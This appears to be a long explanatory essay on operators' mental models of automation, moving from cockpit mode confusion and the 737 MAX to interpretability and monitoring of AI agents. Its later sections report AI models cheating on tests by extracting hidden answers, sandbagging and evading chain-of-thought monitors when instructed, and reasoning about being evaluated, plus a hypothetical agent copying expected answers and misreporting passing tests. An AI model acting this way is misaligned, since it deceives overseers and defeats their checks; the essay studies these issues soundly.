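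They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, asking when the system had surprised them and which modes they did not understand. The 135 who replied described 28 cases of mode changes that nobody had commanded. Another 38 reports concerned the logic of programmed descents. In one, a crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet at air traffic control's request, but left the planned 31,000 feet in the computer. The aircraft then failed to start its descent at the programmed point, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out why. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path.

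The psychologist Earl Wiener summed up pilots' problems with automation in three questions they commonly ask: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods added a fourth, "how in the world did we get into that mode?" In Wiener's survey of Boeing 757 pilots, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them.

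Sarter and Woods also observed ten crews in 15 simulator training sessions. The crews soon learned "recipes" for the standard tasks, but in later sessions they still had trouble explaining how the modes affected one another. Some could describe what the automatic throttle did during a normal take-off but could not apply this knowledge, which psychologists call "inert", to an aborted take-off.

For the last study, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, averaging about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. An observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilots did, and the pilots answered questions during quiet parts of the flight. Fewer than six had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing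 the route. The harder tests gave different results:

| Test | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots | 4 disconnected the automatic throttle without prompting |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 named both |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
| Leave the automatic approach mode | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

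The aborted take-off shows why understanding the process was not enough. Sixteen pilots said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake, which would normally slow an aircraft. But below 64 knots the automatic throttle was still driving the engines towards take-off power, and would have pushed the levers forward again. Of the four pilots who disconnected it, one did so only because he thought this was standard procedure.

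The simulator also revealed problems that the pilots had not known about. When the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway failed, some took several minutes to notice that its indications had disappeared from the display they were looking directly at. In the debriefing, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots who use only the few modes they know well can go years without discovering such gaps, and a survey cannot reveal gaps that nobody has noticed.

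These percentages do not measure how often pilots get into trouble on ordinary flights. The researchers built the scenario around difficulties they already knew about, and the survey had a low response rate, so pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to respond. Experience helped with some tasks. After entering a new target, five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent*, a full-mission simulator study of the Airbus A320, found that mode errors and surprises still occurred in this newer aircraft.

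### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737-300 pilots had at least been trained in the automation that confused them. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, as summarised in the Associated Press article *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if MCAS malfunctioned.

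The head of the investigating committee went further, saying in a statement quoted in PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS". MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was off by 21 degrees according to AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash*. The design had other flaws that better training would not have removed.

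The crew that flew the same aircraft the day before had met the same fault and survived. They switched off the system that moves the stabiliser, the horizontal tail surface that MCAS moved to lower the nose. They needed only a rule for unwanted stabiliser movement, not a model of MCAS. They did not report the fault after landing, so the next crew did not know about it.

The crew of flight 610 had to find the right response amid several alerts, repeated MCAS activations and calls from air traffic control. The final report, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, also criticised their manual flying, use of checklists and communication, and said that similar weaknesses had appeared in training. The missing information about MCAS was therefore one cause among several, but a pilot who knew about the system would have had a reason to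 expect the nose to go down again after each correction.

Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, after MCAS again responded to a false sensor reading. By then Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin about the fault, so the accident is weaker evidence about what happens when pilots don't know about a function.

### How detailed must the model be?

Pilots cannot learn everything about their automation, and do not need to. The crew that survived the MCAS fault did not know its cause. Designers need a way to decide which details operators can safely do without.

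In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) presented a well-known theorem about regulators, which are anything that responds to a system in order to control an outcome. They claimed that a regulator must share the structure of what it controls (a relation called isomorphism) to be as successful and as simple as possible. If this applied to operators in the ordinary sense of the word "model", a good operator would need a complete internal copy of the machine.

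The proof shows much less. It defines the best regulator as the one that makes the outcome most predictable, as measured by entropy (uncertainty in bits). If a regulator picks at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state of the system, it could make the outcome more predictable by always giving the response whose outcome is already more common. The best regulator therefore never picks at random between responses with different outcomes. When several responses lead to the same outcome, the simplest regulator always gives the same one. That regulator has exactly one response for each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call this correspondence a model.

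Suppose a tank's water level is equally likely to be low or high. Opening the inlet when the level is low, or closing it when the level is high, brings the level back to normal. The wrong action leaves the tank dry or makes it overflow. A regulator that tosses a coin gets a normal level half the time, a dry tank a quarter of the time and an overflow a quarter of the time, so the entropy of its outcomes is 1.5 bits. A regulator that follows the rule "open when low, close when high" always gets a normal level, so the entropy of its outcomes is zero. The rule assigns one response to each state and therefore counts as a model, even though it would not help an operator to recognise a leak.

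Predictable outcomes need not be good ones either. If shutting down the factory always produced the same outcome, a regulator that shut it down whatever the water level would also keep the entropy of outcomes at zero, and it would need no information about the tank.

johnswentworth (2023), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, puts the main point in terms of equivalence. An optimal regulator without unnecessary noise behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then chose a response, but it does not have to do this internally. The post modifies the theorem and gives conditions under which an optimal, minimal regulator must build an internal model. A comment on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* cites the mathematician John Baez, who doubted that the 1970 paper proves what it sets out to prove. Neither version tells a designer what to teach, since operators are not optimal regulators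 and a designer cannot assume that they carry no unnecessary information.

### Running the machine and the operator's model together

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann gave designers a more useful test in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). The test treats the operator's model as a second, usually simpler machine, and checks whether someone who followed that model perfectly would always know what they needed to know about the real machine.

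1. Describe the machine as a set of states, and list the transitions between them. A transition takes the machine from one state to another when an event occurs, such as a button press or the aircraft reaching an altitude.
2. Decide what the operator must be able to tell apart to do the task. Put machine states in the same class if the operator does not need to distinguish them.
3. Write down the operator's model in the same form, using the manual and training, and including only events that the operator can notice. Put its states into the same classes.
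4. Start both machines together and apply every event that can happen. If the operator cannot notice an event, the model stays where it is. Record each pair of states that results, and continue from each new pair until no more appear.
5. Inspect all the pairs.

The operator's model is adequate if every reachable pair agrees about the class, and about which changes the operator can make from there. Degani and Heymann distinguish three kinds of failure:

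- In an **error state**, the machine is in one class and the operator's model is in another.
- In a **blocking state**, the operator can cause a change in the machine that the model leaves out.
- In an **augmenting state**, the model includes a change that the machine will not make.

The automatic approach mode in Sarter and Woods's simulator illustrates the last two. Seven pilots knew no way to leave it, although three ways existed, so their models had a blocking state. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would switch the mode off, so their models had an augmenting state. If air traffic control had ordered an immediate turn to avoid another aircraft, either gap could have delayed the turn.

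The search always ends if the machine and the model both have a finite number of states. A machine with 100 states and a model with 20 form at most 2,000 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. The search also covers sequences of events that no pilot met in a simulator.

### An autopilot that drops its target

Pilots have encountered this invented autopilot's fault in practice. In a 1995 case study, *Oops, It Didn't Arm*, Everett Palmer of NASA described a simulator flight in which a crew adjusted a setting while the autopilot was levelling off, and the aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude.

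The pilot sets a target altitude of 10,000 feet and uses a wheel to choose the rate of climb. The autopilot starts in the state "climb". When the aircraft comes within 1,000 feet of the target, the autopilot enters "capture" and begins to level off. Once level, it enters "hold". But if the pilot turns the wheel during capture, the autopilot drops the target and enters "free climb", in which it keeps climbing.

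The table gives the autopilot's next state after each event. A dash means the event cannot happen in that state. Any new target is well above the aircraft.

| Current state | Pilot turns wheel | Aircraft comes near target | Aircraft reaches target altitude | Pilot sets new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | Climb | Capture | – | Climb |
| Capture | Free climb | – | Hold | Climb |
| Hold | Hold | – | – | Climb |
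| Free climb | Free climb | – | Free climb | Climb |

The pilot has learned a simpler model with two states, "climbing to target" and "level at target". In this model, turning the wheel changes only the rate of climb. The aircraft levels off when it reaches the target, and setting a new target starts another climb. The model has no separate state for capture, because during capture the aircraft is still on its way to the same altitude.

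The pilot must be able to tell whether the aircraft is climbing and will stop at the target, is already level there, or is climbing and will not stop. "Climb" and "capture" both belong to the first class, so it looks safe for the model to combine them. Running the two machines together shows that it isn't:

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb | Climbing to target | Yes |
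| Aircraft comes near target | Capture | Climbing to target | Yes |
| Pilot turns wheel | Free climb | Climbing to target | No |
| Aircraft reaches 10,000 feet | Free climb | Level at target | No |

The mismatch begins when the pilot turns the wheel, before the aircraft has done anything unexpected. Suppose this happens at 9,400 feet and the pilot chooses a climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute. The aircraft passes 10,000 feet 24 seconds later and keeps climbing. If the pilot takes another 20 seconds to notice, the aircraft will be 500 feet too high, halfway to traffic at 11,000 feet.

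If the pilot leaves the wheel alone, the autopilot reaches "hold" just as the pilot's model reaches "level at target", and the two agree. The four machine states and two model states have eight possible pairings, of which five are reachable and two are error states. Setting a new target after an error puts the autopilot in "climb" and the model in "climbing to target", so they agree again. A pilot can therefore make this mistake, correct the altitude and keep using the same wrong model.

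The example gives a rule for simplifying a model. A designer can combine two machine states if they belong to the same class and every event takes both to states that the model also combines. The designer can't combine "climb" and "capture" because turning the wheel keeps the target in one and drops it in the other. Heymann and Degani later gave an algorithm that applies this idea systematically to find the simplest adequate models and interfaces.

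### Changing the model or changing the machine

The airline can teach pilots a larger model that distinguishes "climb" from "capture" and includes "free climb". In this example, that model needs all four of the autopilot's states. The display must also show clearly when capture begins, and the pilot must look at it, because a pilot who knows the rule but not the current mode will not know whether turning the wheel has dropped the target.

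Alternatively, the manufacturer can make the autopilot keep the target when the pilot turns the wheel during capture, so that the wheel changes only the rate of climb. In the machine's table, the entry for turning the wheel during capture becomes "capture" instead of "free climb". Only three pairs are now reachable, and all three agree, so the original two-state model is adequate. The new design needs a limit on the climb rate near the target, or the aircraft might arrive too fast to level off smoothly. A pilot who wants to keep climbing will have to set a new target.

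The second repair is better for this autopilot because it removes a rare case that pilots would otherwise have to remember under pressure. It may not be possible on an aircraft already in service, or where another task depends on the old behaviour. Sarter and Woods recommended fewer and simpler modes, but recognised that manufacturers add modes to suit different customers and operating conditions. Where modes must stay, they suggested signalling changes through sound or touch, since pilots' eyes are already busy, and displaying the automation's past and predicted behaviour.

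Requiring the crew to confirm every input might also catch the mistake, but this would add work during busy parts of a flight. A warning that appears only when the autopilot drops the target would interrupt less.

### What the method cannot check

The machine must have a finite number of states, and someone has to know those states and the transitions between them. Cockpit software has finitely many states but can still be too large to analyse whole. Ten subsystems with five modes each have nearly ten million possible combinations. Analysts therefore leave out details and divide continuous quantities such as altitude into bands. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) describes such methods as proving properties of "an appropriately scaled model" of a system. A model of the 737 MAX that included MCAS but left out sensor errors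 would not have revealed the danger on flight 610.

The result also depends on the classes chosen in step 2. If the designer of the invented autopilot had asked only whether it was on or off, the two-state model would have passed. People who know the work need to check the classes, because the calculation covers only the distinctions that someone thought important enough to include.

Degani and Heymann's test also assumes that operators hold the model they were taught. The pilots Sarter and Woods studied had forgotten parts of theirs, simplified others, or failed to apply facts they could recite afterwards. A design team can write down the model that pilots reveal in a simulator and test it against the machine, though the team may need different models for different pilots. Even a pilot with the right model can miss a mode indication and lose track of the current state. An adequate model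 lets pilots follow the automation, but does not ensure that they will, or that they keep the manual skill to take over.

### Why a learned system does not fit

A learned AI system does not meet the condition that someone knows how the machine works. Engineers wrote the rule that switches an autopilot from "climb" to "capture", so they can put it in a table. A neural network's behaviour comes from a very large number of values set by training, and nobody has written down its modes or the events that change them. A language model's response can also depend on everything in the text it has received, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible inputs that are only ten pieces long.

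A computer running such a system has a finite number of states, but too many to check one by one. An analyst would have to group them into a manageable number of classes and show that states in the same class respond the same way to every relevant event. Tests can reveal a pattern, such as an AI agent asking before it deletes a file, without showing that the pattern will hold after the agent reads an unusual document. Finding no mismatch in a thousand trials is useful evidence, but it doesn't amount to checking every reachable pair.

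Degani and Heymann's method can still apply to the conventional software around an AI agent, although this goes beyond the machines they analysed in 2002. Suppose a program lets an agent read files, lets it change them only after the operator approves, and blocks it from sending anything outside the company. Those permissions form a finite machine that engineers designed. If approving one change also permits all later changes in the same session, but the operator believes each change needs its own approval, running the machine and the operator's model together will find the error state. The check can establish which files the agent can change, but not which changes it will make.

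## Choosing the level at which to describe an AI system

Degani and Heymann's test requires a list of the machine's states, and nobody can write that list for a trained neural network. The person who oversees an AI agent still has to describe it to predict what it will do. Rasmussen raised this problem in his 1979 report, remarking that plain information about internal anatomy cannot represent a system that adapts or learns. He considered purpose a better basis for modelling such a system, through what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls intentional models.

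A language model's developers can read every number inside it and still cannot tell from those numbers how it will behave. The purpose of each part is also less certain than it was in the machines Rasmussen studied, because no engineer designed the parts of the network for particular functions.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do, and used a chess computer to illustrate them. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the machine's material and the laws of physics. They could in principle predict every move, but it would take far too long. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the machine works as its designer intended. If they know that the program searches three moves ahead, they can predict some of its mistakes without knowing any electronics.

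The intentional stance treats a chess computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are. An observer can predict that it will probably take its opponent's undefended queen without knowing how the program works, but the prediction fails if the program plays badly. Dennett thought that describing a system as having goals is justified when doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. An operator can therefore use the stance without settling whether an AI agent really wants anything.

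Suppose an operator asks an agent to book the cheapest train that arrives before noon. The operator can predict from the goal alone that the agent will compare fares and ignore afternoon trains, but not that it will confuse two time zones and book a train that arrives at one o'clock. Dennett generally reserved the physical stance for breakdowns, but an operator could not foresee a mistake like this by studying the chips.

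### Marr's levels and Rasmussen's

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed three levels for understanding any device that processes information. In his 1982 book *Vision*, he explained them with a cash register. The first level, computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition gives the right bill whatever order the goods are entered in. The second level covers how the register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them, such as writing them in decimal digits and carrying from right to left. The third level is the hardware, which might be gears or transistors.

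These levels correspond only roughly to Rasmussen's five and to Dennett's stances:

| Rasmussen | Marr | Dennett |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Computational theory: why | Intentional stance |
| Abstract function | Computational theory: what | Intentional or design stance |
| Generalised function | Representation and algorithm | Design stance |
| Physical function | Hardware | Design or physical stance |
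| Physical form | Hardware | Physical stance |

Marr's scheme is better at describing a single computation because it can represent the choice between decimal and binary digits, which fits awkwardly into Rasmussen's hierarchy. Rasmussen's scheme better connects the computation to the work around it. It separates the shop's need to charge customers correctly from the addition that serves this need, so it can describe a cash register that adds correctly but uses last year's prices.

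Both schemes are easier to use when someone already knows what the device is for. The maker of a cash register can explain that it adds, but researchers studying a trained network have to find out what it computes, and it may use a method they hadn't considered.

### An AI agent at five levels

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It passes each token through a series of layers, and at each layer it produces a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what it has computed so far at that point in the text. An AI agent combines a language model with ordinary software that carries out the commands the model writes.

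An operator might ask an agent to repair a faulty program, with automatic tests to check the result. Describing this agent with the abstraction hierarchy extends Rasmussen's scheme to a kind of machine he did not study.

| Level | Description of the agent | What people can observe today |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Giving the operator a program that works | The intended purpose; people have to infer from behaviour what purpose the agent serves in practice |
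| Abstract function | Taking in, deriving and using information, such as which line contains the fault | Part of it, from experiments, written reasoning and records of the agent's actions |
| Generalised function | Features, which are patterns of activity that represent something, and circuits, which are groups of features that affect one another | Some of them, through experiments on the network |
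| Physical function | Arithmetic in the network's components, such as copying information from one place in the text to another | Every step, for anyone who can run the model on their own computers |
| Physical form | Chips, and the stored weights, which are the numbers set by training | Every weight, for the developer and for users of models with published weights |

The weights arguably belong one level higher, since the same weights can run on different chips, but moving them would make little practical difference. A more important difficulty is that the links between the levels are missing. Nobody can explain why a component of the network is there without experimenting on it, as an engineer can for a pump. The operator of a power station knows the middle of the hierarchy well, whereas the developer of a language model knows the bottom completely and what the top is intended to be, but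 only scattered parts of the middle.

An operator who cannot look inside the model can still use the level of abstract function. Each fact in the agent's report has to come from somewhere, even though information is not conserved as water is, because a computer can copy it freely. The agent learned the fact in training, read it during the task, inferred it from what it read, or made it up. If the agent reports that the program passes every test, but the operator can see from the record of its commands that it never ran the tests, the operator has found a mismatch like the missing kilogram of water in the factory's tank.

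### What researchers have found in the middle levels

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025. In this method, researchers replace parts of the network with a more interpretable component, a "cross-layer transcoder", trained to reproduce what those parts do. They run a prompt through this replacement model, record which features become active, and graph how those features affect one another and the answer. To check the graph, they can change a feature in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

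The researchers first demonstrated this on simple behaviours of an 18-layer model, then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one result, which the software developer Willison (2025) picked out on his blog, the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. This suggests that some of the processing depends on meaning rather than on the words of one language. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. A graph can also be wrong about the original model even when it describes the replacement correctly.

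Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something narrower: the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the vector at one layer would affect the model's output, both immediately and later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts, because in a single prompt a change might make a word more likely for some reason peculiar to that prompt. The result for each layer is a matrix, J, which they use to give every token a score:

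scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here h is the vector at that layer, "norm" rescales the result, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for possible next tokens. Sorting the scores gives a readable list of words.

For example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether the model was using this concept, they swapped the amount of the vector that lay in the "spider" direction with the amount in the "ant" direction. The answer changed from 8 to 6.

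They repeated this with 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. Exchanging the intermediate concepts produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This exchange took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers did, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs. If the direction for "ant" simply contained some of the direction for "6", both exchanges should take effect at the same depth.

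A further experiment tested whether these readable directions affect the model's answers more than the rest of its activity does. The researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's activity over different prompts that implied the concept. They then split this vector into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The readable part typically explained only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the readable part.

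Other processing does not depend on these directions. When researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as the model read a Spanish passage, it named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, likens this to the difference between a deliberate plan and the unconscious control of posture.

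The difference also resembles one Rasmussen observed in people, who can report their reasoning about an unfamiliar problem but cannot explain a practised skill. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that what is automatic for a language model only partly matches what is automatic for people, and that they cannot predict which tasks will use the readable directions.

### How much of the behaviour do these results explain?

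The percentages above measure different things, so a designer cannot combine them into one figure for how well researchers understand a model. The 70% comes from an intervention that worked on 35 of 50 short questions whose intermediate step the researchers already knew. In a broader test, they replaced one country, month, animal or number with another and checked whether the change carried over to several questions about it. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Number words did worst, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens uses the wrong direction for them.

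The lens also captures only a small part of the model's internal activity. Typically about 25 of its word directions are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation. It labels each direction with a single token, so a concept that no single token names may not appear clearly. A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. Anthropic's researchers were also studying their own company's models, although they have made readouts available for some open models, which outsiders can examine.

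Researchers can now identify some functions inside an AI system by experiment, change them and predict the effects. This weakens Rasmussen's case for leaving a system's internals out of its description, although the weights alone are as uninformative as he would have expected. The research does not explain what an agent does while it works on a program for hours.

This could help with monitoring. In a model that the researchers had deliberately made prone to writing malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so a developer could run it on many conversations and send the suspicious ones to a person. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim this would be enough. A model that had practised a harmful behaviour often enough might carry it out automatically, as it continues Spanish prose, with no sign of it in the directions the lens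 can read.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that the model they studied relies on these steps. When they removed the model's most active readable directions, its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly. They interpreted this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

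Written reasoning therefore gives an overseer evidence about abstract function without access to the network. OpenAI tested how useful this reasoning is for monitoring, using 13 evaluations in 24 simulated environments, and found that monitoring it was far more effective than monitoring only the outputs. In a separate study, OpenAI found that its reasoning models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought, which made it less likely that they could hide something there.

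A chain of thought is still a report and can leave things out. The power-station operators who thought aloud for Rasmussen hardly mentioned the reasoning behind their routine actions, although they had no wish to deceive him. An AI system's report may also change as developers train it. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues helped write a mid-2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

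About fifteen months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with its GPT-6 Astra model, described Astra as harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI scored this control at 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The Stack, a technology publication, quotes OpenAI as finding that monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths", so the decline was not limited to very short answers.

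Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. In these tests, Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them when the task was sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The spider experiment makes this plausible, since a model that can work out an intermediate step internally doesn't need to write it down. But more capable models may be able to do longer tasks this way.

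The cause of the decline is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, so the model could do more of its work between one written word and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of the reasoning. Their alarm did not necessarily mean that the loops had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

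OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than Sol overall. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. A safety team should find out how much that flagging relied on the models' written reasoning. If a model puts less incriminating information in its reasoning, it could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. OpenAI similarly concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

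### Predicting an agent from its purpose

Rasmussen's alternative was to start from the system's purpose. The designer of an engineered machine has a reason for including each part. A neural network's circuits result from selection instead. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way improves the score on the training tasks, so a circuit exists because it helped raise the score or accompanied something that did.

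The score used in training is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. For example, a developer might reward an agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent can earn the same reward by repairing the program or by finding the expected answers and writing code that returns them. If finding the answers is easier, training may strengthen that behaviour, and the agent will then serve a different purpose from the one the developer intended. The operator's description of the agent will be wrong at the top level, which states its purpose, even if the rest is right.

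METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, found behaviour of this kind when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. Sol's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

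The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much even when the model's behaviour is the same. A model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the time horizon is below 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 40 hours. Discarding the four cheating attempts leaves three successes out of six, which puts the horizon at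 exactly 40 hours.

METR did not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. How to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who wants to know how often the agent will deliver honest work should count cheating as failure, but would learn too little from the resulting figure about the agent's ability to get past obstacles, since finding a hidden file also takes skill.

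METR noted that prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence how much a model cheats. A fixed goal of getting a high score would not explain this by itself. Sol might instead have learned a narrower habit that appears only when a task looks like a test. These two descriptions lead to different predictions if an operator explains that a person will judge the program and that the tests do not count. An agent pursuing approval then has less reason to look for the expected answers, whereas an agent acting from habit may look for them anyway.

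Such tests are less informative when a model can tell that it is being tested. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases in which Astra reasoned in writing about how it would be graded, rewarded or monitored. In a later revision, OpenAI emphasises that it measures this only where it appears in the chain of thought. The lens may reveal some cases that do not appear there. Gurnee and colleagues found that the words "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens during safety evaluations, and that removing those concepts could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

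METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. If OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, METR reasoned, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR added that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. This is a second reason to look closely at Astra's lower number of flags. The decline may mean that OpenAI's training worked, but it doesn't by itself rule out METR's concern. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions as a result.

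### Goals or mechanism?

Describing an AI agent by its goals is practical because most operators have no other description they can use. They can't inspect the weights of a commercial model, and a list of active features would not help them decide whether to let it send an email. A description of its goals is short enough to remember and applies to situations that nobody has tested. It may also remain accurate after an update that changes every weight.

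Several goals can fit the same record of behavior. An agent that repairs a hundred programs properly may be trying to help the operator, or may never have found an easier way to pass the tests. The intentional stance also assumes that the agent is competent, so it is little help in predicting mistakes. An operator who believes that an agent "wants to protect the data" may not expect it to confuse two folders with similar names and delete the wrong one.

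Studying an AI system's mechanism can help researchers decide between goals that predict the same behaviour. They can change an internal concept and observe the result, which is stronger evidence than another example of good behaviour. For now, they can do this mainly for short tasks and for concepts they know how to name, and they need access to the network. A description of the mechanism also contains no standard for judging it. A circuit that finds hidden answers may work perfectly, and people need to know what the agent is for before they can call the circuit a fault.

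The choice of level therefore depends on what a person needs to know:

| Level | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What will the agent probably try to do in a new situation? | What mistakes it will make, and whether another goal fits equally well |
| Abstract function | What information did this result depend on? | How the network processed that information |
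| Generalised function | Which internal concept affected the answer, and what happens without it? | Anything that the known features do not cover |
| Physical function | Is the network's arithmetic running correctly? | What the numbers represent |
| Physical form | Is this the same model that we tested last month? | Nearly everything about how it behaves |

The question about physical form is easy to overlook because a supplier can replace the weights while the product keeps its name and the agent describes its task in the same way. Earlier tests may no longer apply after such a change.

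Suppose the agent in the earlier example reports that the repaired program passes every test. The operator sees in its command log that it opened a file of expected answers and copied them into the program. The operator can reject the work and block access to the file without knowing anything about circuits. The developer may then retrain the model until it stops opening such files. The developer needs evidence from inside the network as well as new tests to find out whether the model has lost the tendency to look for answers or has only become better at hiding it.

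## Measuring what people believe about an AI system

An operator who believes that an agent always repairs programs honestly has little reason to open its command log, so they won't find out if the agent copied the expected answers. Since nobody can list a neural network's states and compare them with the operator's mental model, an analyst has to ask people what they believe or infer it from what they do.

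A single mistaken belief about an AI system can have serious consequences. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a proposal for a research workshop, gives the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore. That file tells Git, a program that records a project's history, which files to leave out of the record. Programmers often list files containing passwords there, but this does not necessarily stop an agent from opening them. The programmer may therefore send passwords to the company that runs the model without noticing.

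### Methods for finding out what someone believes

Sanchez and colleagues group the existing methods by who leads and what the participant produces. The researcher leads in interviews and open-text questions, while participants lead when they think aloud during a task or "teach back" (explain the system to someone else). Participants give fixed judgements on comprehension scales and prediction tests, and in drawing and card sorting they produce something for the researcher to interpret. The table shows how six of these methods might reveal the programmer's mistake.

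| Method | What the programmer does | Does the mistake show? |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Answers questions about the agent | If the researcher asks about files |
| Thinking aloud | Says what comes to mind while using the agent | If a listed file comes up during the session |
| Teaching back | Explains the agent to a beginner | If the programmer thinks file access is worth teaching |
| Drawing | Draws the agent and everything it can reach | If the drawing is detailed enough to include the listed files |
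| Comprehension scale | Rates the statement "I understand what the agent can read" | No, a confident programmer gives a high rating |
| Prediction test | Says whether the agent could repeat a password from a listed file | Yes, the answer is wrong |

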